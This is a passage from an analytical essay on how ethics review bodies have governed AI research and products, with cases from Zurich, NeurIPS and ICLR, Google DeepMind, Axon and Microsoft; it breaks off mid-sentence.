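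404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and that the researchers decided not to publish. A university spokesperson told the outlet that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding". The committee has since said it intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Coordination would probably have prevented this experiment, since the moderators would have objected. But unless the university also makes the committee's refusals binding, researchers could ignore them again.

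The Zurich committee had identified the main problems about seven months before the first comment appeared, but it had no power to enforce its judgement.

### NeurIPS: statements, checklists and flags

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main places where AI researchers publish, required every author to include a section on the broader impact of the work, good and bad. The following year, Prunkl and colleagues argued that such requirements could make ethical reflection part of how institutions work (cited in Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, 2026). Studies of what authors wrote, including those by Nanayakkara and colleagues and by Ashurst and colleagues, found that the discussion of harms varied a good deal.

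The conference also piloted an ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers could flag papers that concerned them, and a team of ethics experts would then look at those papers. But the conference could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021 (Liu and colleagues, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation*, 2022). That year the organisers also made the impact statement encouraged but optional, asked authors to concentrate on negative effects, and introduced ethics guidelines and a checklist. They described the review as "educational, not prohibitive". The next year's ethics chairs similarly gave its purpose as improving awareness and engagement among authors and reviewers (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, 2022).

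The checklist asks authors whether their research conforms with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics "in every respect" and whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a justification. *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated checks of reproducibility, answers yes to the first question and adds one sentence saying that its authors have reviewed and followed the code. That may be enough for a paper of this kind, but a careless author could write the same sentence.

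If a reviewer flags a paper, ethics reviewers read it and write their own reviews. In 2025 and 2026 the conference tried to limit the exposure of authors and reviewers (Chen and Hyland, 2025; Hyland and Moss, *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers*, 2026). It does not publicly label flagged papers. The authors and the main reviewers see the ethics reviews, without names, while the authors can still respond. After the final decision, authors whose papers are accepted may publish their ethics review. This protects people from mistaken accusations, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how the conference treats serious cases.

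The ethics reviewers only advise, and the conference's programme chairs decide which papers to accept. The ethics chairs are also researchers, as were most members of the NIH's first recombinant DNA committee. Both ethics chairs for 2026, Stephanie Hyland of Microsoft Research and Emanuel Moss of Intel, work in industry.

Few papers fail on ethical grounds, as far as the published figures show. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted several papers on conditions and rejected one. NAACL, a conference on computational linguistics, accepted seven papers conditionally that year; according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most of them had to clarify matters such as their studies of human subjects. For the next two years NeurIPS (2023) gives the number of flags but not of rejections:

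| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 10,858 | 13,321 |
| Papers flagged for ethics review | 474 | 502 |
| Share flagged, all papers | 4.37% | 3.77% |
| Share flagged, main track | 3.48% | 3.20% |
| Share flagged, datasets and benchmarks track | 25.06% | 10.96% |

The 2023 ethics chairs believed that the trends showed researchers taking ethics more seriously. The counts are also consistent with reviewers flagging papers less readily. Flags for discrimination, bias or unfairness in the main track rose from 47 to 122 over the same period. Part of that rise must come from a change in the form, which in 2023 required reviewers to name at least one area of concern. In 2022, 80 of the flagged papers had no named area, and for another 38 the reviewer had ticked "I don't know".

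### What authors do after a flag

Flagging a paper could be worthwhile even if it never led to a rejection, as long as it changed what researchers do. Nishi and colleagues tested this with papers from another large AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. The number of flagged papers at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

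Reviewers flagged 2,498 papers over those years, and 1,857 of these were withdrawn or rejected. The team searched for later public versions of those 1,857 papers and confirmed 446 by reading each one alongside the original submission. They then compared the passages that dealt with the reviewer's concern. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they described the work, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76 later versions (17%) had different methods or procedures. In these, the authors had removed information that could identify people, added a safety evaluation, obtained consent or restricted access to their data.

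The team also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped these concessions from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next conference's reviewers might never mention it. Three authors agreed to an interview. One described peer review as "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip.

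The 17% is only a rough guide to the influence of flags. It could be too low because the sample excludes projects abandoned because of a flag, as well as accepted papers, where reviewers had more influence. It could also be too high, since some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The count also treats every flag as deserving a response, although when a reviewer has misunderstood a paper, the right response may be to change only the wording. Four researchers sorted the papers by hand and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they report no measure of how often they agreed. Even so, 217 papers with no relevant change at all is a lot for a process meant to educate.

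Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence when they submit to a new conference, so that they can't hide a flag by submitting the paper elsewhere. An independent ethics reviewer there could reassess the concern. They also suggest that conferences ask for a short ethics submission before the research is far advanced. Conferences would then have to review many projects that never become papers, and they already need hundreds of volunteers for ethics review. In 2023, 396 people answered the NeurIPS call for ethics reviewers.

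### Before the work or after it

Review before the work starts can change the choice of data, the design of an experiment or the decision to do it at all. But the reviewers have only a plan and some promises to judge. In 2021 the founders of Stanford's review were arranging for grant holders to report each year on any changes that affected their statement. In the 2026 call, Stanford asks for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not mention the promises made to the panel.

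Reviewers who come in after the research is done can see what the researchers did, but by then they can do little about the data or the people involved. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that later review should complement prior approval, which they think some researchers have come to treat as a formality. The Zurich case supports them, since the committee had seen the proposal but nobody at the university seems to have checked whether the researchers had followed its advice until the moderators complained.

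Offering advice on request takes fewer resources. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) suggests that conferences or professional bodies recruit experts whom authors can consult, as Northeastern University and the universities of Pittsburgh and Utah have done. But researchers who see no problem with their work are unlikely to ask. Stanford's panel avoids this because every applicant has to write a statement.

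Neither kind of review covers much of what frontier developers do. A university panel has no grant to withhold from them. Conference reviewers see only the papers that a company submits, and a training run, a test of dangerous capabilities or the internal use of an agent may never be described in one. A company that wants to publish can also put a report on its own website. Rejection matters much less to a company that sells access to its models than to a doctoral student who needs publications. It would also come too late if the model had already caused harm during training or customers were already using it.

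Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie ethics review to a resource other than grants, such as permission to hire staff or interns. At a frontier developer, the obvious choice would be computing time, because no large training run can start without it. If a team needed the review body's approval to receive its allocation, the body would have roughly the same power over the run that Stanford's panel has over a grant. Its position would be weaker, though, because a company's management controls the computing time, often wants the run to go ahead and can change the rule.

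## Google and DeepMind: a succession of ethics bodies

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI company, tried to use a contract to guard against a change of rules. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg started the company in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014, and the founders negotiated for an ethics board that would limit what Google could do with an AGI. Google and DeepMind have since set up several more review and advisory bodies, but in 2026 some DeepMind staff were asking for an independent one.

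### The ethics board of 2014

*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for 1843 magazine, cites a person familiar with the sale who said that both companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the panel. If this account is right, the board had a stronger legal claim over DeepMind's work than any later body is known to have had.

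Outsiders could not check on the board. The public learned of it through a leak to a news site. The Guardian reported in 2017 that DeepMind had since confirmed that the board existed but refused to say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. DeepMind also declined to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement. It is unclear what became of the board.

The board's main power also depended on the creation of AGI, which might never happen. Hodson does not report that the board had any say over the experiments DeepMind was running in the meantime, or who would decide whether a system counted as AGI. Enforcing the board's power would have been difficult too, because Google's parent company was DeepMind's only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can usually replace the directors who would have to bring a claim against it. Hodson thought Hassabis could also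 keep Google at a distance through the loyalty of his researchers, who could easily find work with a competitor, and the good publicity DeepMind brought its owner.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

In February 2016 DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman. Its main product, Streams, was meant to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened, which required sensitive records from National Health Service hospitals. Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. The panel published reports, and its members owed DeepMind no duty of confidentiality, so they could publicly say what they thought of the company.

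One of them, Mike Bracken, asked Suleyman to give the members the governance powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed, according to several people Hodson interviewed. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of the exchange. Bracken resigned in December 2017, worried that the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that its freedom to speak made it "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected.

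Huppert had a point, since few companies let reviewers publish whatever they like. But the panel's lack of other powers began to matter in November 2018, when Google announced a health division of its own and, five days later, said that DeepMind Health would become part of it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. Without the powers Bracken had asked for, the panel could criticise the move but not delay it.

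Suleyman had written in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind maintained that the merger did not break this promise, because contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals agreed, and running Streams would not entitle Google to use the data for its other products. DeepMind may have been right, but many people had probably trusted the promise because DeepMind was separate from Google, and Google could end that separation at any time. The hospitals had contracts and could withhold their consent, while patients had to rely on Suleyman's promise.

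In 2017, DeepMind also started a unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, to conduct and fund research on AI's effects on society. DeepMind (2017) presented the unit's outside Fellows as independent thinkers who would advise it. They helped write principles for the unit's research, which is different from reviewing the company's experiments.

### Google's advisory council of 2019

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google responded by publishing a set of AI principles. On 26 March 2019 its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced Google's own outside review body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to help the company keep to those principles.

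MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) lists eight members, including a philosopher, an economist and several machine learning and robotics researchers. The council was to examine Google's projects and plans and report on whether any violated the principles. It had no set agenda and no veto, but Walker said its reports "will help keep us honest".

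Critics immediately objected to two members. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and appointing her so soon after Maven was tactless. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics cited her record on gay and transgender rights and the foundation's statements on climate change. Google closed the council a week after announcing it, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note in *How to design an AI ethics board*, so it can hardly have reviewed anything. The council is therefore weak evidence about whether advisory review works, but it is a clear example of how first appointments can cause trouble.

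Walker also said that Google already vetted its projects internally. For example, he said, it had decided against selling face recognition because of possible misuse, but had released a lip-reading algorithm, despite worries about surveillance, because it judged that the benefits were greater. Google evidently could turn down a product without an outside council, but outsiders had only its own account of how it made either decision.

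### The attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders do not seem to have thought the 2014 agreement was enough. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports, citing the author Sebastian Mallaby, that Hassabis and Suleyman tried to take the company out of Google. They persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards an independent DeepMind, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to release the company, but Google kept it.

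A separate legal structure would have done more than a contract, because the people in charge of DeepMind would no longer have answered to Google. But once Google owned the company, only Google could grant such a structure. The founders had a much stronger bargaining position in 2013, when DeepMind had plenty of cash and could have refused to sell. Anyone who wants an ethics body to survive a takeover should probably settle its rights, and who can enforce them, before the sale.

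Google left DeepMind largely alone for some years, and Hodson found little interference by 2019 outside the health division. But on 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took charge and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Sen (2026) reports in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* that employees regard the change as a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Hassabis may still have influence as chairman, but an arrangement that relied on one founder's authority is now weaker.

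### Internal review and the release of AlphaFold

The body with the best-documented effect on a decision was DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and other DeepMind staff (2022) write in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* that the committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and specialists in safety, security and policy. They used operating principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, among other things. The committee also oversaw the company's human rights policy, according to Schuett and colleagues.

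In 2019, some DeepMind researchers complained to Hodson that they had to get through several layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper to a conference or journal. He attributed this to DeepMind's fear of alarming the public about AGI, so the approvals may have had little to do with ethics.

AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, came up for review around the time of a 2020 contest in protein structure prediction. DeepMind realised that the system might do very well, and asked how AlphaFold could speed up biological research, what unintended consequences it might have and how to share it responsibly. The company lacked expertise in several of these areas, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

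Their advice covered three subjects:

- Misuse. DeepMind began cautiously, in case AlphaFold helped someone to make a harmful protein. The discussions persuaded it that the system would not make this meaningfully easier, because so many practical obstacles would remain. Many of the specialists argued for free and widespread access.
- Uncertain predictions. DeepMind had considered leaving out the predictions in which AlphaFold had low confidence. The specialists convinced it to keep them and to show how reliable each part of a predicted structure was likely to be. A biologist could then use the reliable parts and study the rest by other methods.
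- Fair access. Research on some tropical diseases gets little money, and the specialists encouraged DeepMind to offer practical help to the groups that worked on them.

The committee then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* along with the code. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body, it opened a free database that at first covered every protein in the human body and by 2022 held more than 200 million structures. The database marks regions of high and low confidence. DeepMind also partnered with groups such as the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative. Hassabis told TIME and other reporters that the assessment had found that "the benefits far outweigh any risks". As of September 2022, DeepMind knew of no misuse.

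The decision to keep the uncertain predictions is a clear case of review improving a release. The developers consulted outsiders who knew something they did not, and did so early enough to act on the answer. But the account comes from the company and does not name the specialists. Their main advice was also welcome, since a free release of AlphaFold was bound to bring DeepMind praise. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that the committee's members regularly suggested research "to change or slow", but give no example of a project that the committee stopped. The AlphaFold case is therefore little evidence of what would have happened if the specialists had advised DeepMind to keep the system to itself.

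DeepMind was less open with some later models. For AlphaMissense, a model for research on rare genetic diseases, it published the code but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. An article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology cites a report that DeepMind's responsible AI team and one anonymous outside biosafety expert had assessed that decision. The article criticizes DeepMind for then restricting AlphaFold 3 more tightly than this precedent would suggest. DeepMind may have had good safety reasons, but it may also have had a commercial one, because Hassabis had by then founded Isomorphic, a company that designs drugs with AI. Critics could not tell which had counted for more.

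### The council that came after

The Institutional Review Committee was still meeting regularly in mid-2023 (The Next Web, 2023). By September 2024 the company, now called Google DeepMind, had a Responsibility and Safety Council with much the same task. Belias (2024), the company's head of product policy, writes in the presentation *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* that the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations. The council looks like the committee's successor, or perhaps the same group under a new name.

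The word "evaluates" leaves unclear whether the council can refuse a project or only give an opinion on it. If it can refuse, the senior managers of a wholly owned company can presumably overrule it. Belias presents the company's governance as guided by Google's AI principles, which give reviewers a common standard, but Google can change them.

### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's 2018 AI principles included a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed that commitment from its public website in February 2025, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports. DeepMind had also listed weapons and surveillance among the things it would not pursue in its own operating principles, which it described in 2022 as consistent with Google's.

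A change like this can weaken a review body without altering its membership, budget or procedures. Reviewers who judge projects against a company's principles would have had to object to a weapons project in 2024. A year later they could still call it unwise, but they could no longer cite a published rule against it, so management would not have to overrule anybody to proceed.

The change soon mattered in practice. In April 2026 Google announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense that allows the military to use Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Critics, many of them Google employees, said the agreement had few enforceable limits and could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. One defence of the agreement is that elected governments, not technology companies, should decide how a country arms itself. That defence is weaker where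 the law has not caught up with the technology, because "lawful" then rules out very little.

Competition made the old pledge harder to keep. A company that keeps such a limit alone can lose business to its rivals and be punished by the customer. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted comparable contracts, according to Mint. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged this in court.

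### Staff demands for an independent ethics body

More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the Pentagon agreement. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind in London voted by 98% to seek formal recognition for the CWU and Unite. They wanted Google to end the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries, restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics oversight body and let individuals refuse work they found morally objectionable. Their request for an independent oversight body suggests that they did not consider the existing council independent.

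The 98% refers only to members of one union, and a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. Others at Google also objected, and some staff had already tried other channels. In *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (The National, 2026), one developer said that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had given "non-answers" at staff meetings. In 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees who had taken part in protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

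Google has responded about union recognition rather than the ethics body. On 20 May it declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public conciliation service. It described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The CWU welcomed the offer and expected a ballot.

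The talks did not settle the matter, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that can order a recognition ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) cites WIRED's report of the application. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had left the talks to personnel staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

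At the start of December, staff expected to vote soon, but winning might not get them an ethics body. Two employees told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that the company now argues a union may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts and technologies its members work on. If that argument succeeds, Google could recognise the union and still decline to discuss the demands that started the campaign.

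Steinhorn also reports that Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work, made the employment contract public. It barred researchers from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of their lives, a clause the company is looking to amend. Any member of an internal review committee who had signed such a contract would have risked breaching it by saying publicly that management had ignored the committee, whereas members of the DeepMind Health panel were free to say so.

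The staff have a means of enforcement that the earlier bodies lacked. The developer who spoke to The National raised the possibility of a "research strike", or of stopping work on improvements to Gemini, and Google would struggle to replace the researchers. An ethics body with that support would be harder to ignore than the 2019 council. But a strike requires many people to agree that a decision is seriously wrong, which seems more likely over a weapons contract than over a questionable test of a new model. The campaign is also mostly about who uses the company's technology. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Liguori sees the danger in human decisions about deployment and thinks talk of "rogue" models distracts from them. An ethics body designed around her concerns might therefore never review how models are trained.

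## Axon: a board that resigned

In 2018 Axon, an American police equipment company, founded an AI ethics board of outside experts. Axon makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon that about 94% of US police agencies issue, and is the country's largest producer of body cameras. Board members had to keep Axon's unreleased products secret but could otherwise criticise the company in public. Most of them resigned in 2022, and the board disbanded soon afterwards.

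### Members, money and promises

*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (Axon AI Ethics Board, 2019) lists eleven members with backgrounds in AI, law, civil liberties and policing. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested others, and the board ratified those suggestions. Each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of the two annual meetings. Axon also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to help pay for staffing the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board and later its chair.

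Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined to join, some because members had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In an April 2018 letter, about 40 organisations told the new board that its work would have no legitimacy unless people from heavily policed communities were central to it. They also wanted the board to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras, whatever the safeguards.

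In the board's operating principles, Axon promised to let the board discuss any new AI application with substantial ethical risks before launching a product. It also promised to explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how someone might misuse them. Employees with concerns could go to a board member who acted as ombudsperson, or to an Axon employee outside the AI team's chain of command. The board advised Axon but did not approve products.

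The non-disclosure agreements covered products under development. Members could discuss a product freely once Axon made it public, but they had to stay silent about products that Axon abandoned. The board reported that Axon had answered every request for information. In early meetings, Axon's presentations left little time for discussion. Axon then began to send short videos and other material in advance, and timed the meetings so that the board could comment before a design was too far along.

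Axon had promised to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work, according to the trade site Biometric Update. Three came out in four years: two in 2019 and a review of 2020 in February 2021.

### Face recognition and licence plates

The first report dealt mainly with face matching, which compares a face with those in a database. Board members and Axon's staff worked through three possible uses on body cameras: identifying drivers who have forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families have registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. The board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for any body camera. It performed poorly in real conditions and made more errors with women, young people and people of colour.

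The board would reconsider its refusal if the software became far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. Even then, it wanted each community to decide through an open, democratic process, and it wanted Axon to limit what the cameras could do so that police could not use them for other purposes.

The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products at all, and Axon replied on 27 June 2019, the day the report came out. The Policing Project's press release, *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019), announced that Axon had agreed to keep the technology off its products. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, made a narrower promise. According to Complex, he said that Axon "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". That left Axon free to continue its research, put face matching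 in products other than body cameras, and reverse its decision later.

Axon probably gave up little by making this decision in 2019. It had told the board that nobody on its staff was working on face matching for a product, and a body camera's battery could not have supported continuous scanning through a shift. Axon also faced pressure from outside the board, as some cities were banning police use of the technology. Still, Axon could have said nothing, and its public commitment made any later reversal easy to notice.

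The board published its second report in October 2019, just as Axon announced that it would make automatic licence plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing cars. According to Sundquist's *License-plate readers pose threats to equity and privacy* (2019), the board found that the benefits "appear real", but that nobody knew how far police achieved them. The board called for regulation of the whole industry. According to *Axon Ethics Board* (2019), a summary by the privacy group EPIC, it also recommended public review before any police force used the readers, and said that an alert alone should not justify stopping a car.

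Axon started selling license plate readers regardless. A later press release advertises two fixed plate-reading cameras alongside a mobile one. Still, the board's members believed they had persuaded the company to promote legislation on plate readers, so they may have influenced its lobbying more than its products. They had a clearer success with a software tool for collecting social media data, which Axon withdrew after they objected.

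### A drone armed with a Taser

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire from a distance. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's review, which took more than a year. With Axon's agreement, the board considered only the use it found most persuasive, which was replacing a gun when an officer faces an armed person. Officers often use a gun in that situation because a Taser reaches at most 25 feet. A Taser on a drone might let the officer stay back and avoid killing anyone.

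The members first designed the safest pilot they could. A human would decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the rules. Local legislators would have to authorise the drones, and the public would eventually see video of each incident. Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. The evidence was mixed. For example, one study found that overall use of force in Chicago rose by 10% after officers received Tasers and gun use did not fall, although force declined after Axon changed its training materials.

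The board then voted eight to four against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The minority pointed out that US police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority doubted that police would follow the rules. The country has some 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one often find work at another.

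Competition was an argument both for and against launching. A careful launch by Axon, the market leader, could set a high standard for everyone else. It could also bring in rivals with fewer safeguards, and Axon might then weaken its own to keep up.

The board was just starting to write up its reasons when, in late May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The next days went as follows, mostly according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022):

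- On 31 May an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company would go ahead with armed drones and present them as an answer to school shootings. Friedman called an emergency meeting that night. The board had about 48 hours to respond, and he repeatedly urged Axon not to proceed.
- On 2 June Smith announced the plan. The press release mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words in. Some hours later, after many hostile reactions, Axon posted the board's full objection on Twitter.
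- On 3 June Smith took questions on Reddit. He said that the drone was still only an idea and that the ethics board would "have a say in this decision".
- On 6 June nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

Sources disagree about how many members the board had by then. The resigning members' account, Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), gives no total but mentions the 8–4 vote. A press release from the same day gives 13, while Friedman and his co-authors later wrote that nine of 12 had left. A total of 12 fits the 8–4 vote, but a large majority resigned either way.

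The members resigned because of what Axon planned and because it had broken its promise to consult them. The plan was very different from the one they had spent a year on, since it put armed drones in schools and relied on constant camera surveillance, which they had warned against for years. Their lack of authority was not the reason they left, as they had known from the start that they could only advise and had seen Axon reject their advice before. Smith seems to have been attached to the idea for some time, because he had proposed drones in schools in a 2019 book (Fortune, 2022).

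Smith said he had gone public to start a wider discussion. Friedman replied, in an Associated Press story carried by Fronteras Desk (*Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*), that Axon could not have produced anything for a couple of years, so it had no reason to bypass the board. Friedman's argument is stronger, because two more months of review would not have delayed the drone.

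Smith's stronger argument for not giving the board a veto was that he had filled it with people sceptical of the police. If it had governing rights, he wrote on Reddit, he would have had to balance it with members more sympathetic to the police. A panel of critics may well find problems that a more balanced panel would miss, and few companies would let such a panel run the business. But this argument only explains why Axon might overrule the board after hearing it.

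### What replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that an Axon executive vice president led the council, and that a year after the council was created, Axon's website had neither its reports nor its operating principles. Axon also appeared to have removed the old board's reports from the site, though the Policing Project continues to publish them. Axon still calls the council independent in its press release *Connected for Safety*.

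The pause on the drone did not last long. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A spokesman told The Markup that the armed drone was still in Axon's research pipeline, but that it was at an early stage and Axon had no product for sale.

Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that looked for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. As many as 50 officers wore them, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The trial closely resembled the use of a "most wanted" list that the board had discussed in 2019. Friedman told the Associated Press that he was worried.

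It is debatable whether Axon broke its word, since Smith had only ruled out selling the technology "at this time" and software can improve a great deal in six years. It is fairer to judge Axon by whether the trial met the board's conditions. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the cameras searched the watch list whenever an officer was recording, and that possible matches went to trained officers for review. That partly addresses the board's fear that a false match would make an officer on the street treat an innocent person as dangerous.

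The other conditions look less secure. The software came from Corsight, and Essex Police in England had temporarily stopped deploying the company's system after an initial assessment indicated possible demographic bias. The Edmonton Police Commission, the local oversight body, had reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object. But Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police had no approval for it, and the police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not have to wait for permission. This fell short of the open process with public input that the board had in mind.

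In 2019 the members had intended to judge for themselves whether the technology was ready, but by 2025 they could only comment from outside. The council that replaced them may have discussed the trial, but unless it publishes its advice, nobody outside Axon can compare that advice with what the company did.

The old board's published reasoning has outlasted its influence at Axon. Biometric Update quoted a critic of the trial who called it "baffling and risky" for Edmonton to test what Axon's experts had warned against. He could make that argument because the board's 2019 report was public.

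### Failure, or publicity that worked

The resignations can be read as a sign that the board failed. Axon ignored a clear vote after a year's work, broke its promise to consult, replaced the board with a less open one and later returned to both technologies. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, told The Markup that ethics is good but that "law needs to be a backstop".

On the other reading, publicity was the board's only real power, and it worked. Neither the vote nor Friedman's private appeals had stopped Smith, but he paused the project within four days of announcing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thanked the public and the board members for thwarting the plan, though EFF (2022) disclosed that one of the nine was on its staff. The public outcry began before anyone resigned, so it is hard to say how much the resignations added. Axon was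 probably more exposed to bad publicity than most companies, because its customers are public agencies that answer to elected officials.

The second reading explains the events of June 2022 better, but it overstates what publicity achieved, because Axon went on exploring the drone after public attention moved elsewhere. It also leaves out the board's quieter influence. According to the 2019 report, the members' advice had already changed which products Axon developed and how it designed them. Outsiders cannot check this, but it is plausible, and Google's 2019 council did not have time to do as much. Resigning was a step the members could take only once, and it ended both that influence and their access to Axon's plans.

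Their freedom to speak also depended on Axon. Friedman and colleagues could publish their report on the drone because Axon had already made the project public. Axon had agreed beforehand to a public report on the board's decision, but the non-disclosure agreements did not require it to. If it had refused and gone on developing the drone in secret, the nine could have resigned without being free to explain why.

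## Microsoft: internal review that lasted, and a joint board with OpenAI

Microsoft's ethics reviewers are its own employees, unlike the members of Axon's board. Their first committee, Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research), started in 2017, and the review process it designed was still in use in 2026. Microsoft also shared a safety board with OpenAI and reportedly bypassed that board at least once.

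### From a committee to an office

Aether brought researchers and executives together in working groups. Microsoft lists groups on sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, explaining AI reasoning, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice. Some built software, such as Fairlearn, a tool for detecting and reducing bias. The sensitive uses group did the work most like an IRB's. In Aether's first year, the group proposed criteria for deciding which applications needed special review before deployment, and Aether then set up that review.

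Microsoft later handed the reviews to an Office of Responsible AI with its own staff. According to Microsoft, the office writes internal rules, helps employees and customers follow them, reviews sensitive cases and works on public policy. So the office that reviews the company's products also helps it influence the laws that will apply to them.

The office works from a rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft drafted in 2019 and first tried out on a few groups. In ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, Natasha Crampton, now the company's chief responsible AI officer, said she expected it to reach the whole company in 2021. Microsoft published a revised version in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and has since rewritten the whole document.

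Aether is now less central. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* mentions it alongside Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly and provides executive oversight. Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so he helps oversee the review of technology he is responsible for.

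### One case: a tool for radiologists

Employees must report an AI system for Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria:

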